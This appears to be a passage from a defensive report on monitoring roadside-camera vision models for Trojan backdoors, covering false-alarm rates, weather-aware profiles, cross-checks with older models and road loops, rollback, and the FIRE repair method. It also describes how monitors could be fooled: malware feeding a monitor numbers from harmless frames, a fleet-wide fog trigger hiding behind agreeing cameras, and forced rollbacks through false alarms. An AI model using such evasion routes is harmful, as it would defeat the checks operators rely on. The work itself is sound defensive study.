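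### One alarm a second

At 864 million frames a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one frame in 10,000 would raise 86,400 false alarms a day, or one every second. If each took ten seconds to review, the authority would need 30 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the trigger appeared in one frame in a million and the monitor caught every one, the reviewers would find 864 real cases a day among about 87,000 alarms.

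Published monitors have much higher false-alarm rates. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that tracks how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and sets its threshold for one model at a target rate of 10%. The table shows what such rates would mean for the cameras if they carried over:

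| Monitor | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical monitor | 0.01% | 86,400 |
| DetectViT, lowest of four | 0.17% | 1.5 million |
| TERMon | 1.03% | 8.9 million |
| DetectViT, highest of four | 5.94% | 51 million |
| Layer-to-layer monitor | 10% (target) | 86 million |

Combining several frames helps. TERMon raises an alarm only if at least two of the last three images are flagged. If each image is flagged independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

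$$P=3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

For $p=1.03\%$, the false-alarm rate is about 0.03%, or 273,000 false alarms a day across the fleet. Requiring four flags in six images would reduce the number to about 94 a day, which a small team could handle.

Neighbouring frames are far from independent. A strange-looking trailer or a patch of glare can stay in view for ten seconds and cause ten flags in a row. Sateesan and Dushku therefore recommend using clean images in their original order to test rules that require several flags. These rules are also more likely to miss a Trojan that acts on only one or two frames.

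The authority could avoid most of this work by using software to count the flags by region, hour and weather. Staff would then see only the groups with unusually high counts, rather than reviewing single frames. This would help detect a fog trigger that affects hundreds of trucks, but would do little to detect one that hides a single truck.

### Profiles for each kind of weather

Models without trojans also make more mistakes in fog, heat and heavy rain, so a monitor with a single all-weather profile will raise many alarms in bad weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues measured this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using a model that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. One of their monitors compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. In the densest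 simulated fog, the model was wrong on 29.3% of the images, and this monitor caught 96% of those errors. But it also wrongly rejected 66.6% of all the images, which was nearly every image the model had got right. A box monitor on the model's internal values wrongly rejected only 9.0% but caught just 27% of the errors.

Even on the ordinary test images, these two monitors and a third, which checks the aircraft's position and angle, together caught only about half of the errors and wrongly rejected 31.1% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical systems.

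The remedy is to make the profile depend on the conditions. Suppose the authority divides each hour of video into 360 blocks of ten seconds and counts the blocks in which the model reports a truck. If a trusted model reports one in a share $p_e$ of blocks under conditions $e$, and a new model does so in $k$ of $n$ blocks, the deviation in standard deviations is

$$z=\frac{k-n\,p_e}{\sqrt{n\,p_e(1-p_e)}}$$

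Let $p_e$ be 5% in clear weather and 3% in fog, partly because the trusted model misses some trucks. In one foggy hour, ten cameras with an honest model would report trucks in about 108 of 3,600 blocks. This matches the fog profile but is 5.5 standard deviations below the clear-weather profile, so an authority using only the clear-weather profile would get a false alarm every foggy morning. If the ten cameras had a Trojan model and reported only 40 blocks, the count would be 6.6 standard deviations below the fog profile. A single camera with that model would report about 4 blocks instead of 11. That is only 2.1 standard deviations too few, which would happen by chance too often in a fleet of 10,000 to justify an alarm. Traffic also varies from day to day, so the real thresholds would have to be wider.

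Information about the weather should come from outside the model. Nazar, a system that *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes, does this for phones and similar devices. Each device reports whether its input seems to have drifted from the training data, and a shared log combines the report with the time, the location and the weather, which it can look up from a weather service. The system then searches the log for conditions that go with drift. One of its measures is the risk ratio, which for fog would be

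$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{fog})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{no fog})}$$

Nazar is designed to find ordinary causes of error, such as snow, so that the operator can adapt the model, so a high ratio is not evidence of a Trojan. But if fog increased the number of flags threefold under the May model and twelvefold under the June model, the authority would have good reason to look at the foggy frames. The log can reveal only conditions it records, so a heated sign would show up as an odd location, if at all.

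Rare conditions are the hardest to profile because there is so little data. TERMon's limits exclude about one clean image in 1,600 at each end of each range, so estimating them takes several thousand images per class. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class for traffic signs and had to enlarge their boxes by 10% to compensate. A camera that records dense fog at dusk twice a year may capture only a few trucks in it. The authority can pool footage from many cameras, but neighbouring cameras will have recorded the same fog.

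Running a trusted model on the foggy footage is a safer way to build the missing profile than using the June model's output from its first few foggy days. If the June model is a Trojan with a fog trigger, a profile built from its output would include its false reports as normal behaviour in fog.

### Comparison with an independent source

After the rollout, the authority could keep comparing the May and June models by running both on each camera. This needs no weather profile because both models receive the same live frames.

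Running both models doubles the computation. The camera could avoid most of the extra computation by running the May model on one frame a minute. An hour of fog would still provide 60 comparisons, but a truck in view for ten seconds would have only a one-in-six chance of appearing in a compared frame. Versions without a trojan also disagree, and if they differ on 1% of frames, the fleet would record 8.6 million disagreements a day, so the authority would again have to count them by type and weather.

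A second sensor doesn't share the model's weights or its input. Wire loops under the road can count vehicles and estimate their length, for example, and fog doesn't affect them. Suppose the loops register 20 trucks in a foggy hour and the camera reports none. If an honest model misses 30% of trucks in such fog, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is

$$0.3^{20}\approx 3.5\times10^{-11}$$

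An unusually dense patch of fog could hide several trucks in a row, so the misses are not really independent, but chance would still be a poor explanation. If the camera misses only one truck, the loops provide very little evidence of a trojan, because a clean model would miss it 30% of the time.

Other cameras in the same place are useful when an attacker has altered the model on only one of them. They are much less useful when every camera has the same Trojan:

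| Source of comparison | Trojan on one camera | Same Trojan on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| May model on the same camera | Reveals it if the May model is clean | Reveals it if the May model is clean |
| Nearby cameras with the June model | Reveal it | Reveal it only if the trigger is not visible to them |
| Loops or radar | Reveal it | Reveal it |

These entries all apply only if the trigger has appeared and the errors are frequent enough to stand out. If every camera in the fleet carried a Trojan triggered by fog, neighbouring cameras would all report an empty road, and their agreement could falsely reassure the authority. If the trigger were a heated sign that only one camera could see, that camera's reports would still differ from its neighbours'.

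If the trigger did not occur during the trial on the first 100 cameras, none of these comparisons would have found anything. A staged rollout can still help later if the authority leaves some cameras on the old model. It could keep 500 cameras on the May model for another month, each at a junction that also has a June camera. When fog arrives, both groups will film the same traffic in the same weather, so the May cameras will provide a reference for those conditions. This solves much of the problem of rare weather, with the small drawback that 5% of the fleet has to wait for its improvements.

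### Who watches the monitor

An attacker who controls a camera's operating system can make the monitor report that everything is normal. Sateesan and Dushku reduce this risk by making the final decision in separate hardware, which can send its alarm directly to an external safety controller. But in their prototype the camera's ordinary processor would still calculate the eight numbers, and they assume nobody tampers with them. Malware could supply the numbers from a harmless frame instead. To prevent this, both the monitor and the code that calculates the numbers would have to run in a TEE or in dedicated hardware.

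A Trojan that consists only of altered weights can't edit the monitor's software, so on-device monitoring is more trustworthy against a model poisoned before signing than against an intruder who has broken into the camera. Loops and radar are a good safeguard in both cases, provided their data reaches the authority without passing through the camera.

### Rollback and fallback

When an alarm seems genuine, the most obvious response is to return to the May model. This is quick if each camera still has that model in its second storage slot and the maker has already signed a manifest that permits its use. Devices that harvest their own power may lose power during the change, and Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss saved checkpoints and a fault-tolerant bootloader for this problem. Before the cameras restart, they should save the suspicious frames and a copy of the weights in memory, or investigators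 may never learn what happened.

Rollback also restores any errors the June update was meant to correct. If it happens automatically after every alarm, an attacker who can cause false alarms can keep the whole fleet on an old model. A sensible compromise might be to let single cameras roll back automatically but require a human decision to roll back all 10,000.

A device that cannot wait for that decision needs a fallback. For a car, this could be a simple controller that uses radar to keep its distance, slows down and stops somewhere safe. Because it has few functions, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a neural network. It must also be good enough for regular use, because monitors like those in the runway study would activate it on nearly a third of ordinary images even though the model was right.

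A roadside camera might fall back to reporting "unknown" and sending the frame to a server. This helps only if a person or program then examines the frame. Otherwise, a smuggler can pass undetected whether the camera reports "unknown" or "empty road".

### Repairing the answer while the model runs

A third response is to correct the model's answer on the spot. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, start from the observation that a trigger often shifts a network's activations in roughly the same direction for every image. If $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $\hat b_i$ is the estimated shift, FIRE replaces $a_i$ with

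$$\tilde a_i=a_i-\hat b_i$$

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. It makes two estimates of the shift and averages them. One is the difference between the average activations of triggered images and those of 100 clean images. The other compares triggered images with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves, on the assumption that blurring damages the trigger more than the real content. FIRE tries the layers in order and returns the first answer that differs from the original one. Its estimates improve with each triggered image.

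The table gives the share of triggered traffic signs that the model read correctly. ZIP, the method used for comparison, cleans up the picture with an image generator. On signs without a trigger, the three models were 96% to 97% accurate.

| Trigger | No repair | ZIP | FIRE, first triggered image | FIRE, tenth triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 3.73% | 6.25% | 76.53% | 86.95% |
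| Pattern blended over the whole image | 0.27% | 31.25% | 34.61% | 61.89% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 7.06% | 31.25% | 20.29% | 42.32% |

Across 21 combinations of model, dataset and attack, FIRE beat ZIP in nine cases on the first triggered image and in all 21 by the tenth. FIRE took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, while ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.6 seconds. Shrinking the image and padding its edges took 3 to 5 milliseconds, but beat FIRE's tenth-image result in two of the 21 cases.

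FIRE relies on another detector to select suspicious images, and it treats every selected image as triggered. Ahlers and colleagues tested the effect of detector mistakes. On one set of models, average accuracy on the tenth image fell by 1.22 percentage points when 10% of the selected images were clean, and by 4.25 points when 20% were. In the road authority's case, with 86,400 false alarms and 864 real ones a day, 99% of the selected images would be clean. The estimated shift would then describe little more than the difference between unusual frames and ordinary ones. Because FIRE looks for an answer that differs from the original, it could also replace many correct labels with wrong ones. The published results give accuracy only for triggered images, so they don't show how often this happens.

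Fog would cause a further problem for FIRE. Blurring a foggy picture doesn't remove the fog, so one of FIRE's two estimates would probably miss the trigger. The other would measure the full difference between foggy and clear frames, not just the Trojan's effect. A camera that still has a clean May model could use that model's answer for any suspicious frame, which would be easier than repairing the June model's answer and probably more reliable.
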